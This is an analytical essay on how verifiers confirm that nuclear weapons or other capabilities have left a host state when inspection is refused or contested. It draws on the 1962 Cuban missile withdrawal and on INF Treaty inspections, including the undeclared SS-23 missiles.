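# Verifying that a disputed weapon or capability has left a host state when inspection is contested

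## What has to be proved when a capability leaves a host state

Verifying a withdrawal means establishing that a weapon, or another capability that other states fear, has left the country that hosted it. In 1962 the Soviet Union agreed to remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba, and the United States had to find out whether it had. By 2026 international inspectors had lost track of Iran's stock of enriched uranium. The same problem would arise if the owner of AI chips, the processors specialised for training or running large AI models, agreed to remove them from another country. Withdrawal is difficult to verify when inspection is contested, meaning that someone with the power to refuse on-site access refuses it, limits it, delays it or attaches conditions.

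### Owner, host and verifier

A withdrawal has up to three parties. The owner is the state or company that controls the capability and is to remove it. The host is the state where it is located. The verifier is the state or international body that must be satisfied that it has left. Either the owner or the host can block an inspection by refusing consent.

In Cuba, the Soviet Union owned the weapons and accepted inspection, but Fidel Castro, as host, refused to allow inspectors on the island. In other cases the host may be willing and the owner reluctant. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires each member to declare whether there are any nuclear weapons on its territory, including those owned by another state. *Evidence of absence* (2018), a study by Podvig, Snyder and Wan for the UN's disarmament research institute, considers a hypothetical former host that wants to go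 further and demonstrate to other members that the weapons have left. But the owner may prefer to keep the weapons' numbers and locations secret. Where one state is both owner and host, as Iran is, its refusal alone blocks all access.

Patton and Podvig point out in *Verification Without a Treaty* (2025) that a state may invite its counterparts to inspect an object and they may decline. The inviting state decides what visitors will see, so its rivals can always dispute the result.

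### Four claims that run together

The claim that a capability has left a host state can mean that the declared items left, that the declaration was complete, that nothing came back, or that the items no longer exist or are somewhere else. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

To show that the declared items left, the verifier needs a list of them and a way to check what leaves against it, such as serial numbers, photographs of cargo, or measurements at the port. This evidence can be very good, but it covers only the items on the list.

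The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear material, separates the correctness of a state's declaration from its completeness, which is harder to prove. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the agency concentrated on declared facilities until the 1990s, when it discovered undeclared material at undeclared places in states that had accepted full inspection. To judge completeness, a verifier needs a baseline, which is a count or estimate of what was there before the withdrawal began. The baseline helps only if it comes from a source other than the declaration, such as production records, intelligence, or cloth swipes that pick up traces of past nuclear work. Suppose the verifier estimates that the state had 40 to 60 items, and 45 leave. A perfect count of the 45 rules out any original total below 45, but as many as 15 items could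 still be in the country.

Showing that nothing has come back takes evidence gathered over time, about buildings as much as weapons. The residual capability is whatever remains in the host state after the declared items have left. Podvig and his co-authors count storage vaults and their support equipment as an important capability, because a base that keeps them can take weapons back. Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana had lost its nuclear storage but kept its nuclear-capable bombers, and in 2018 the United States was planning to restore the storage. Some former host bases in Europe appear to keep their vaults in caretaker status. Destroying the vaults makes long-term hosting difficult, though in an emergency an aircraft carrying nuclear weapons could still land on almost any suitable runway.

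Proving what happened to the items requires evidence from outside the host state. The verifier would have to track each item without a break through transport, storage and dismantlement, and would have to get close to objects whose design is secret. National authorities have so far kept warhead dismantlement to themselves. Podvig and colleagues deliberately leave the items' fate out of their proposal for absence verification, which means showing that a place holds none of the items. A major advantage of this approach is that nobody needs access to a warhead. However, a verifier who has checked an empty vault cannot tell whether its contents went to another base or joined the roughly 5,000 retired US and Russian warheads that were awaiting dismantlement in 2018. Whether that matters depends on whether the verifier objected to the weapon or to its location.

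The historical standard of proof is lower than one might expect. Podvig and colleagues review the major nuclear withdrawals of the late Cold War and after, and find none that was fully and directly verified. Governments relied instead on the departure of missiles and launchers, or on circumstantial evidence.

### The tools

National technical means are a state's own satellites, aircraft, ships and signals collection, which it can use without the host's permission. They work best on things that are large, slow to build and hard to mistake for anything else. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how the naval powers limited battleships between the world wars without an inspection clause, since a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. The intermediate-range missiles of the 1980s were harder to track because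 they were smaller, rode on mobile launchers and could move at night, out of the satellites' view.

An on-site inspection sends the verifier's people to the place where the capability is or was. The procedure can be simple. Under New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors who came to check an empty silo first confirmed its coordinates with satellite navigation. The other side then opened the door, and the inspectors looked in from a distance. Such a check establishes the state of one place at one moment. Patton and Podvig stress that agreed procedures also let an honest state prove its compliance by following them.

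Seals and cameras cover the time between inspectors' visits. A seal joins the movable parts of a container so that nobody can reach the contents without opening the seal or breaking the container. Some seals have a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of cable and logs every opening. Together with cameras and visits, seals maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where monitored items are, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again. IAEA inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. A broken seal does not prove theft. Under the agency's practice, inspectors settle the question by checking the material itself, which requires access to it. Seals also provide no evidence about undeclared items.

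Third-party observers come from neither side, and usually work for an international body. They get the access and report only whether the host complies. Both sides have to trust them, and Coe and Vaynman describe why either side might not. The verifier may fear that the observers will withhold evidence of cheating. The host may fear that its adversary has put spies among them, as happened in Iraq in the 1990s, when the CIA penetrated the UN inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

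### From evidence to verdict

None of these tools is conclusive. Patton and Podvig divide verification into monitoring by national means, cooperative measures such as declarations and inspections, and the assessment of everything collected, which they consider arguably the most important part. The assessment includes things that instruments can't measure, such as a state's general openness and its record under other agreements. In 1991 and 1992, Washington and Moscow each pledged to remove nuclear weapons from surface ships, with no provision for checking. Outside observers can be certain that the United States did so because its military planning and procurement are open to view. They have reason to believe that Russia did too, but are much less confident.

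Patton and Podvig also call verification a "deeply political process", by which they mean that the same facts may lead to an accusation of cheating or a quiet consultation, depending on relations at the time. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, similarly found that success in resolving disputes under three treaties often depended more on politics than on technical questions.

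The IAEA has more instruments than anyone else, but it acknowledges in its glossary that absolute assurance is impossible. The agency bases its most favourable finding, that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, on its own judgement that it has found no indications of diversion or undeclared work.

How much is "no indications" worth? Let p be the chance, before the search, that something remains in the host state, and d the chance that the search would find it if it were there. Assume the search raises no false alarms. An empty search can then come about in two ways. Either something is there and the search missed it, which has probability p(1−d), or nothing is there, which has probability 1−p. The chance that something remains after an empty search is the first as a share of both:

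p(1−d) / [p(1−d) + (1−p)]

If the chance that the item is still in the host state is p = 0.2 before any search, a thorough search with a d = 0.9 chance of detecting it lowers that chance to about 2% when it finds nothing. A weak search with d = 0.3 lowers it only to about 15%. Repeating the weak search helps if the repeats are independent. Three of them would detect an item that is present about two times in three, and finding nothing would leave about an 8% chance that it is there. Three satellite passes over the same closed shed are not independent, so they count as one search.

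The verifier's initial suspicion also matters. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that states that expect an adversary to cheat won't sign an agreement until political upheaval on the other side makes them less sure, and that even then they insist on intensive monitoring. The formula shows why, since a verifier who starts at p = 0.5 needs a search with d of about 0.98 to reach 2%.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody can measure p for a hidden stockpile, and d is almost as hard to measure. The IAEA does plan its work around detection probabilities, but for declared items in a known place. The example in its glossary is a check of fresh reactor fuel with a 50% chance of detecting gross defects.

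A refusal of access affects both d and p. It lowers d because the verifier can observe only from outside. It may also raise p, since the IAEA lists obstacles to inspectors' access among the methods of concealing a diversion. How far p should move depends on how often a host with something to hide would refuse, compared with a host that has nothing to hide, so an innocent host's possible reasons for refusing matter. If a guilty host would refuse nine times in ten and an innocent host only one time in ten, the refusal raises p from 0.2 to about 0.69, and an empty search from outside with d = 0.3 still leaves a 61% chance that something remains. If an innocent host would refuse six times in ten, p rises only to 0.27, and the same search leaves a 21% chance.

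### Why a host with nothing to hide may refuse

A host state may refuse inspection to protect its sovereignty, as Castro did, or to avoid exposing its military. Coe and Vaynman model the second reason formally. In their model, one state can arm in secret, and the other can offer it a deal or respond with something costly, such as an attack or its own arms build-up. The first state decides whether to open itself to monitoring. Opening up makes any arming more likely to be detected, but it can also improve the other side's prospects in a war, because inspectors who search a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it.

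A deal with inspections thus needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Because of this trade-off between transparency and security, sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, and the two states go without a deal that would have left both better off. If inspections gave the monitoring side no military advantage, the two states in the model would always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because an honest state would lose nothing by opening up. The trade-off is worst for items that are small, quick to move or similar to civilian goods, because finding them takes more intrusive searches, and for items kept near other secrets.

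By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, though it meant to resume them once sanctions ended, and it was still obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstructed visits involved either Saddam Hussein's palaces or the security service that had concealed the weapons programmes and also guarded his life. At the time, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. In captured recordings, he and his senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. High-level American officials took the refusals as proof of guilt, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Saddam might be protecting himself. The officials had reason to be suspicious, since Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected, but they were wrong to assume that an innocent host would hardly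 ever refuse.

Coe and Vaynman also argue that thorough enough inspections would have satisfied Washington and averted the 2003 war. This is less convincing, because their evidence that such inspections were feasible is the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, when the government with secrets to protect had already fallen.

Open societies refuse inspections for similar reasons. Britain resisted arms inspections in the early 1930s because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal. The 1987 treaty avoided this problem by limiting what inspectors could learn. The American plan covered a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a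 departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the others. Coe and Vaynman similarly attribute a gap in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran to the risk that easy access to military bases could have given the United States targets for a later attack. A state can also try to avoid the problem through demonstrative verification, in which it stages the proof itself, under a public protocol, for others to observe from outside.

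The model has only two parties, but a withdrawal may involve a third when the owner and host are different states. The owner then negotiates the agreement and benefits from it, while the inspections take place on the host's bases. The host may have received nothing in return for that exposure, and it can refuse inspection even if the owner would accept it in full. The verifier must then rely on what the owner can show outside the host's borders.

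## Cuba, 1962 to 1963: counting missiles after the host refused inspectors

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet medium-range ballistic missiles in Cuba. The missiles had a range of nearly 1,800 kilometres, enough to hit Washington. President John F. Kennedy responded with a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to take the missiles home. According to Podvig and colleagues, this was probably the first removal of nuclear weapons under an agreement with at least partial verification. The verification differed from what either government had planned.

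### Castro's refusal

Kennedy had wanted the UN to do the checking. In his letter of 27 October, the *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962), he demanded that the weapons be made inoperable "under effective United Nations arrangements". Khrushchev accepted, and on 28 October, in the *Statement by President Kennedy on Receipt of Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962), Kennedy welcomed the return of the weapons "under United Nations verification". According to Podvig and colleagues, both sides assumed that the UN would confirm the absence of the missiles, but not of the nuclear warheads.

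Khrushchev had made this promise about Cuban territory without Fidel Castro's agreement. *The Missiles of November, December, January, February* (2007), by David Coleman, a historian of the Kennedy presidency, describes how the decision infuriated Castro, who refused to let international inspectors in. U Thant, the UN Secretary-General, told Khrushchev that he would visit Havana and raised the prospect of UN monitors, in a message held by the Wilson Center Digital Archive. He then went to Havana to change Castro's mind. On 31 October Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, told Kennedy's crisis committee that U Thant had failed, according to the Department of State record of the meeting. U Thant brought back only assurances that the missiles would be gone within days.

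His visit also interrupted American surveillance. Kennedy agreed to suspend reconnaissance flights and active quarantine operations on 30 October to give the UN talks a chance, and the flights resumed on 1 November. According to the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*, a report by the Chief of Naval Operations, the new photographs showed that Soviet troops had dismantled the known medium-range sites or were doing so, and had apparently bulldozed the launch pads. The missiles were gone and the Americans did not know where they were, so continuity of knowledge was lost in the first few days, partly because of the suspension.

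### Haggling over a substitute

John McCloy, the head of Kennedy's negotiating committee, and Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the UN, then met the Soviet envoy Vasily Kuznetsov in New York to look for another method of verification. The Soviet Union would accept inspection of the missile bases only after the missiles had gone, and Cuba would not accept it at all. Neither country would agree to the American demand that reconnaissance flights continue.

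The Soviet side proposed that the Red Cross check ships sailing to Cuba, which would have helped to show that no missiles were coming back. Washington found the idea suitable, but the two sides argued about which ship would carry the inspectors. The Americans had a neutral Swedish vessel in mind, though the cost of chartering was a problem. Kuznetsov offered a Soviet ship and said that McCloy had already accepted it, which McCloy denied. In mid-November Washington was still looking for an acceptable way to check incoming cargo.

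To help verify the missiles' removal, Kuznetsov offered photographs of the dismantling. More usefully, he also offered a list of the ships that would carry the missiles, their schedules, and permission for American ships to come alongside and count the missiles. On 5 November he named nine ships, one due to leave the next day and the other eight on 7 November.

That left almost no time to bargain. Telephone records in the Department of State's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath* show American officials dropping one requirement after another on the morning of 6 November. Stevenson's overnight instructions treated viewing the ships from alongside as a fallback, and even then called for all the offensive equipment to be on deck and uncrated. Kennedy would have liked some neutral observers on board, but George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, and McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser,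 thought this unrealistic. Ball worried that most of the missiles might be at sea by nightfall.

He and Stevenson settled for a close view from a ship or helicopter, with the tarpaulins pulled back far enough to show missiles and not dummies underneath. They would not insist on boarding or opening crates. They also gave up on a full inventory of the launch equipment and wanted only to see that enough of it was leaving. "I think this is what we will have to settle for," Ball said.

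### Nine ships

The United States formally accepted the offer on 7 November. Each American captain was to arrange a meeting point with the Soviet ship's master. The Navy put cameras and Russian interpreters aboard its ships, and the Soviet Union agreed that helicopters could photograph the decks if the sea was too rough. Researchers later called this kind of display demonstrative verification, although in this case the two governments had negotiated the rules in private.

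The inspections at sea went badly at first. The Soviet ships did not keep to the agreed route, and Admiral George Anderson, the Chief of Naval Operations, told his commanders to stop waiting and find them. On 8 November the destroyer *Perry* caught up with the *Volgoles* and asked by radio, loudhailer, signal lamp and placard to see the missiles. The master refused. Washington protested in New York and reworded the request to remind each master that his government had agreed to it. The master of the *Volgoles* complied the next morning. The master of the *Leninsky Komsomol* would at first uncover only the nose and tail of one of his eight missiles, and waited for authority from Moscow before doing more.

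The White House was in a hurry too. Kennedy wanted to announce on the evening of 8 November that the missiles were leaving and, if possible, that his forces had counted them. The count took until 11 November because the *Fizik Kurchatov* evaded its pursuers until then. Meanwhile, the Navy delayed its close look at the *Polzunov* so that journalists could watch from the air.

The Navy Department Library report gives these figures for each ship:

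| Ship | Missiles counted | Date of close inspection, November 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| *Alapayevsk* | 0 | 8 |
| *Bratsk* | 2 | 9 |
| *Divnogorsk* | 4 | 9 |
| *Labinsk* | 2 | 9 |
| *Leninsky Komsomol* | 8 | 9 |
| *Volgoles* | 7 | 9 |
| *Metallurg Anosov* | 8 | 10 |
| *Polzunov* | 5 | 10 |
| *Fizik Kurchatov* | 6 | 11 |
| Total | 42 | |

Kuznetsov had said there were 42 missiles in Cuba. Coleman puts the American count at 33 missile transporters on eight ships by 10 November. But the Navy's table for that evening already adds up to 42, including six on the *Kurchatov* marked as probable.

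Under its canvas, each missile had a second, watertight cover, so the sailors saw only a long cylinder with no nose cone. When captains asked what to do about the second cover, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric told them not to request its removal. The Navy also flew a helicopter over the *Bratsk* with a neutron detector, which might have picked up nuclear material. The detector reacted, but the result was inconclusive. Repeat flights over the *Bratsk* and the *Polzunov* found nothing, and the Navy cancelled the rest.

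### From the count at sea to the count on land

The 42 missiles counted at sea matched the number the Soviet Union had declared. That declaration was complete only if Cuba had held no more than 42, and American figures for the total differed. Aerial photographs showed 33. On 30 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, had estimated 48 medium-range missiles and 24 or 32 longer-range ones. If their medium-range estimate was right, six of those missiles were still in Cuba.

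The analysts could follow part of the missiles' journey. Photographs of three of the ships, taken in port or just after departure, showed four, eight and six missiles, the same numbers that the Navy later counted at close range. On 6 November Ball knew from photographs that the Soviets were loading 26 of the 42 missiles. But the Americans had no serial numbers and had not watched the missiles between the launch sites and the docks, so they could compare only totals.

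The best American evidence that the Soviet declaration was complete was that it listed nine more missiles than American cameras had found. A government trying to keep some back would have been tempted to declare fewer. This evidence was weak, because Moscow did not know how many missiles the Americans had seen and had reason to choose a number high enough to cover them. Naval intelligence found no compelling reason to disbelieve the Soviet figure, and the administration accepted it.

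The figure was correct. According to a history published by the Navy Department Library, the Soviet General Staff had planned to send 36 combat missiles and six training missiles for 24 launchers. The Joint Chiefs' figure of 48 works out to two missiles per launcher, but the Soviet plan allowed only one and a half combat missiles for each. The longer-range missiles never reached Cuba. So the baseline was too high, and a verifier who trusted it would have accused an owner that was telling the truth. The same analysts made a much larger error by underestimating the number of Soviet troops. They estimated about 17,000 during the crisis and later 22,000, but there were more than 42,000.

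At the time no one could show any of this to a sceptic. Kennedy had predicted on 29 October that the newspapers would ask how he knew the missiles had left. Cuban exiles soon claimed that the Soviet Union had sent at least 80 and was hiding dozens in caves. Even Rusk wondered, in a meeting that Kennedy secretly recorded, whether the withdrawal was "a gigantic hoax". On 6 February 1963 the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, went on national television with dozens of reconnaissance photographs to settle the matter. Coleman judges that this worked, though the CIA complained that the briefing revealed too much about how the United States gathered intelligence.

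### The bombers

The United States and the Soviet Union also disputed whether the Il-28s had to leave Cuba. These were light jet bombers that could carry nuclear bombs, and Soviet personnel were still assembling them in early November. Kennedy's quarantine proclamation had listed bombers among the prohibited weapons. Khrushchev had promised to remove "the arms which you described as offensive", which Washington read as covering everything on that list. Kuznetsov said that the agreement covered only missiles, and argued that the Il-28 was a slow, fifteen-year-old design for coastal defence.

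Moscow had another reason to resist. It had promised to leave the bombers with Castro, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*. McCloy understood that they already legally belonged to Cuba. Kennedy did not want the settlement to stall over obsolete aircraft, but McNamara and others persuaded him to insist on their removal. By 13 November the administration had decided to lift the quarantine if the Soviet Union agreed to take the bombers back, and to start boarding ships if it did not. On 19 November Castro announced that he would not block the withdrawal. The Soviet Union then promised to remove the bombers within 30 days, and on the evening of 20 November Kennedy lifted the quarantine on the basis of that promise, before any bombers had left.

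The Americans checked the bombers much as they had checked the missiles, and the documents allow a closer match between observations on land and at sea. On 25 November reconnaissance aircraft photographed 13 uncrated bombers at San Julián airfield, some already without engines or wings. Later pictures showed Soviet crews dismantling and crating them. At Holguín, another airfield, crated bombers disappeared between 25 and 27 November, and the Americans again did not know where they had gone.

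On 5 December the Soviet Union supplied a schedule for shipping 42 bombers on three ships. According to the Navy Department Library report, the schedule assigned 15 to the *Kasimov*, 15 to the *Krasnograd* and 12 to the *Okhotsk*. On the *Kasimov*, observers saw 11 fuselages through the open ends of crates and four more under canvas. The *Krasnograd* carried 15 crates of the right size. The *Okhotsk* had three fuselages in plain view, and its crew took the ends off nine crates, for a total of 12. By 7 December the Navy had sighted and photographed all 42.

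The Navy then judged from high-altitude photographs taken on 5 and 6 December that Cuba no longer held any weapon Kennedy had classed as offensive. His classification, however, left out a good deal of weaponry.

### The pledge not to invade

In return for the withdrawal, Kennedy had offered an assurance that the United States would not invade Cuba. Accounts differ on whether he attached conditions to it, withheld it or revoked it. The documents show that the offer was conditional and that the United States then withheld the formal assurance.

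On 5 November Kuznetsov treated the assurance as an obligation and complained that the Americans were evading the subject. The next day Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, told Stevenson that Washington first wanted a way to verify that the weapons were not returning. Stevenson proposed a simpler exchange, in which the Soviet Union would promise not to bring the weapons back and the United States would promise not to invade. He thought arrangements with Cuba could wait, and he doubted that the Soviets could ever secure inspection on the ground.

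Kennedy's committee kept the condition, deciding on 12 November that the United States would consider a guarantee once there was an acceptable arrangement for inspecting ships bound for Cuba. The decision recorded the next day was to withhold the declaration until the two sides had agreed on safeguards against new offensive weapons. The Joint Chiefs also wanted any guarantee to depend on the departure of Soviet personnel, Cuban good behaviour and Cuban acceptance of American flights.

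By 29 November Kennedy had his own reasons for not giving the guarantee. He told his advisers that it would strengthen Castro and be hard to get out of, and that he would rather leave the remaining Soviet troops and short-range missiles in Cuba than give it. The missing inspections gave Washington a legitimate ground for withholding a formal guarantee that it no longer wanted to give. Castro's refusal of inspections may therefore have deprived Cuba of the most valuable thing it stood to gain from the settlement, although Kennedy might have found another reason to withhold it.

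### The warheads nobody saw

When Kennedy lifted the quarantine, 98 Soviet nuclear weapons were still in Cuba. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute at George Washington University that publishes declassified records, uses Soviet military documents to list them: 80 warheads for short-range cruise missiles, 12 for a battlefield rocket called Luna, and six bombs for the Il-28 bombers. They could have destroyed an American landing force or the US naval base at Guantánamo, but they would not have reached Washington from their launchers in Cuba.

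The verification arrangement had never covered warheads directly. A missile on a ship's deck was about 55 feet long, while Rusk guessed that a warhead might measure five or six feet. The Americans counted missiles as a proxy for warheads. This was sensible for the missile warheads, which could not reach most American cities without the missiles. But the proxy works only if the owner has no other way to deliver the warhead. Stevenson and McCloy saw part of this problem on 5 November, when they told Kuznetsov that a missile warhead might, with some modification, go on a bomber. Counting large missiles also gave no information about warheads made for other weapons.

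McCloy asked how the Soviet Union could prove that the missile warheads had left. Kuznetsov answered that everything connected with the missiles would go, including the warheads, "if warheads are indeed in Cuba". The next day Ball suggested a Geiger counter. He thought the chances of achieving anything were very slight, but that the subject was worth keeping "for conversational purposes".

Those warheads probably left on the *Aleksandrovsk*, which was not one of the nine ships on Kuznetsov's list. Robert Norris, a historian of nuclear forces, writes in *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle* (2012) that it sailed on 5 November with 36 warheads for the medium-range missiles and 24 for the longer-range ones. The crew had never unloaded the 24. On 9 November the Soviet side protested that American forces had stopped the *Aleksandrovsk*. It said the ship was not carrying missiles, which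 was literally true. The Navy could not confirm the incident. A day or two later, its helicopters flew their neutron detector over the *Bratsk* and the *Polzunov*, which probably carried none of these warheads.

The short-range weapons stayed longer, and historians disagree about how much Washington suspected. A reconnaissance flight photographed a Luna launcher on 25 October, and Kennedy heard about it the next day. The Joint Chiefs had wanted nuclear warheads of any kind on the list of weapons to be removed. On 7 November, as Kennedy's committee shortened the list, two officials asked whether the Luna should be on it. McNamara said it was not an offensive weapon in the sense they had meant, and the committee left it off. Thirty years later he said the administration had never believed there were tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba.

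Coleman argues that the administration knew tactical nuclear warheads might be in Cuba and accepted the risk. The intelligence agencies could not prove whether warheads were present, and they repeatedly advised officials to assume that they were. The National Security Archive concludes that planners discounted the possibility of tactical warheads even after seeing the launchers. Coleman has good evidence for the Luna, since its discovery led the American commander for the Atlantic to ask for tactical nuclear weapons. His argument cannot cover the cruise missiles, which accounted for 80 of the 98 warheads, because American analysts had mistaken them for a conventional coastal-defence missile and nobody could have accepted a risk they had not identified. In any case, no one in Washington knew how many short-range warheads there were or where the Soviets kept them.

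American negotiators told the Soviets that they were still concerned about nuclear warheads but did not ask specifically about the short-range weapons. Kuznetsov assured them three times in mid-November that no nuclear weapons remained in Cuba, and Khrushchev told Kennedy the same on 20 November. These assurances were false. Moscow had at first intended to leave the short-range weapons in Cuba and eventually give them to the Cubans. On 13 November Khrushchev's deputy Anastas Mikoyan, who was in Havana to placate Castro, told him that even inspectors on the ground would find it practically impossible to locate the warheads.

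Mikoyan was probably right. Inspectors visiting the missile sites would have had no reason to search the bunkers where these warheads were stored, and American intelligence never located those bunkers. The chance of detecting a warhead in a bunker from the air was so low that, by the formula for an empty search, finding none should hardly have changed anyone's mind about whether warheads were there. Castro's refusal made the missiles harder to count, but it was not why the Americans missed the warheads.

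The Soviet Union withdrew the weapons because it came to distrust Cuba. Castro had ordered his gunners to fire on American aircraft, and his foreign minister had written to Cuba's UN envoy that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. Between 20 and 22 November, the Soviet leadership decided to bring everything home. Castro asked Mikoyan to leave the warheads, pointing out that the Americans did not know about them and that Cuba could hide them in caves, but Mikoyan refused.

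Soviet troops loaded the warheads onto the freighter *Arkhangelsk*, which sailed from Mariel on 1 December. The *Okhotsk* left the same port that day with the first three Il-28 fuselages on its deck. The Americans sighted the *Okhotsk* in the Florida Straits but did not know what the *Arkhangelsk* was carrying. On 26 December, more than three weeks after the last warheads had gone, a reconnaissance aircraft photographed ten Luna transporters waiting on the pier at Mariel. Other Luna launchers stayed in Cuba. A Soviet general who had helped plan the deployment first disclosed the tactical warheads publicly in January 1992, at a conference in Havana.

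### The missiles in Turkey

In the other half of the settlement, the United States was the owner, Turkey the host and the Soviet Union the verifier. According to the Navy Department Library report, Khrushchev publicly offered on 27 October to remove his missiles from Cuba if the United States withdrew its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy secretly agreed to withdraw them.

According to Podvig and colleagues, the Jupiters were out by the end of April 1963. The two sides had agreed on no verification, and it is hard to see how they could have, since Soviet observers counting American missiles on a Turkish dock would have exposed the secret deal. Podvig and colleagues presume that the Soviet Union could confirm the withdrawal by national technical means or in some other way. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022) reports that a Pentagon study of the crisis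 drew the wrong conclusions because nobody had told its writers about the exchange.

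## Europe, Korea and Ukraine, 1987 to 1996: treaty inspections, unchecked pledges and a host's demand for proof

In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union again had nuclear missiles on their allies' territory, and this time they arranged for inspectors to observe their removal. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed on 8 December 1987, banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States had such missiles in West Germany, Britain, Italy and Belgium, and a base ready for them in the Netherlands. The Soviet Union had some in East Germany and Czechoslovakia as well as at home. Between 1988 and 1991 the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

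### Inspecting the missiles

Each side first declared where its missiles, launchers and support equipment were, and baseline inspections then checked the declarations. American teams carried out 129 inspections and Soviet teams 31 in sixty days in the summer of 1988, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. A team gave 16 hours' notice and named the site only after it had landed. The inspected side then had one hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there. Inspectors could look into any vehicle or building large enough to hold a banned item, but they could examine missiles only from the outside.

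The missiles then went to twelve elimination sites, where up to 20 inspectors at a time watched crews crush, burn, explode or saw them apart. The Soviet Union got rid of 72 of its SS-20 missiles by launching them unarmed.

When an owner declared a base empty, the other side could make a close-out inspection to confirm that the missiles and equipment had gone and that the structures had been demolished or converted. Until May 2001, each side could also return at short notice, up to an annual quota. Even a Soviet base in Czechoslovakia that was reportedly to become a sanatorium stayed open to return visits, according to a National Academies volume. These visits, which the Americans had never managed to arrange in Cuba, helped to show that nothing had come back.

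The treaty also banned new production, so up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk. The plant had stopped making the SS-20 but still assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The second stages of the two missiles differed in length by only a few centimetres. In March 1989 Soviet officials refused to let the Americans X-ray three railcars carrying missile stages, saying the two sides had not yet agreed that the scanner was ready. The US Secretary of State complained, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and the scanning went ahead. Even willing parties could dispute an inspection, but these two had agreed rules to argue from.

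Inspectors never checked the warheads. Crews removed them before the missiles reached the elimination sites, and the treaty did not provide for counting or dismantling them. As in Cuba, the missiles served as a proxy for the warheads. They were a better proxy this time because inspectors saw them destroyed, but the warheads could outlast them. According to *The September 1991 PNIs and the Elimination, Storing and Security Aspects* (Handler, 2001), the United States still kept the warheads of its ground-launched cruise missiles in its inactive stockpile ten years after it had cut up the last missile.

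### Asking the hosts first

In 1987, three days after the treaty was signed, the United States signed an agreement with its hosts, Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain, that put their consent in writing. Under the US Department of Defense's *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*, the hosts would let Soviet inspectors in but took on no other obligations under the treaty. The United States remained answerable to Moscow for everything that happened at its bases.

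In return, the hosts got a say in how inspections worked. A host could nominate officials to join the American escorts, examine the inspectors' equipment and choose the route to the site. It could also disqualify an inspector who broke the rules. The United States could not accept any change to the inspection provisions that directly affected the hosts without their consent.

However, a host had little say in whether an inspection took place. It could object to a proposed inspector only because of a criminal offence or a past expulsion. It had to approve the inspectors' flight within 90 minutes and help them reach the site in time. A host government could still have turned the aircraft away, but it would have been breaking its own promise, whereas the inspections Castro refused had been promised by Khrushchev.

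The Soviet Union made similar agreements with East Germany and Czechoslovakia. In July 1988 Czechoslovak representatives joined the Soviet escorts when an American team inspected Hranice, a base that Soviet SS-12 missiles had left in March.

### The missiles that had changed hands

East Germany publicized the withdrawal by taking 100 Western journalists to watch SS-12s leave two Soviet bases in February 1988, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. At the time, its own army had 24 Soviet-made SS-23s, another type the treaty banned, and had told nobody in the West about them.

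Two years later the Americans believed this part of the treaty was complete. On 23 February 1990 the Bush administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had destroyed all 957 of its shorter-range missiles, as an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1990) recalled. Within days a newspaper reported SS-23s in East Germany. American satellites then found a launcher and a transporter there, but no missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *E. Germany Admits It Has Missiles Banned by Treaty* (1990). On 7 March the East German government admitted having the 24 missiles and said it had begun to destroy the system. When Washington asked Moscow for an explanation, Soviet officials said Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia had received SS-23s too, the Roanoke Times (1990) reported.

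Early statements suggested that the three countries might have as many as 100 SS-23s. *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (Arms Control Association, 1997) gives a later figure of 72, with 24 in each country. The Soviet Union had handed them over two years before it signed the treaty. It declared and destroyed 239 others, so its declaration left out nearly a quarter of the SS-23s now known to have existed.

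Moscow argued that it had broken no rule, because the transfers came before the treaty and the three allies had not signed it. This was a strong legal argument, and American negotiators had helped create it. During the talks, the Soviet side had tried to include West Germany's Pershing IA missiles. The United States replied that the negotiations were bilateral and could not cover other countries' systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists. West Germany then promised to scrap its missiles voluntarily. Ronald Lehman, the head of the US arms control agency, told a Senate committee that he couldn't call the SS-23s illegal. "But we didn't know they were there," he said, "so they were covert."

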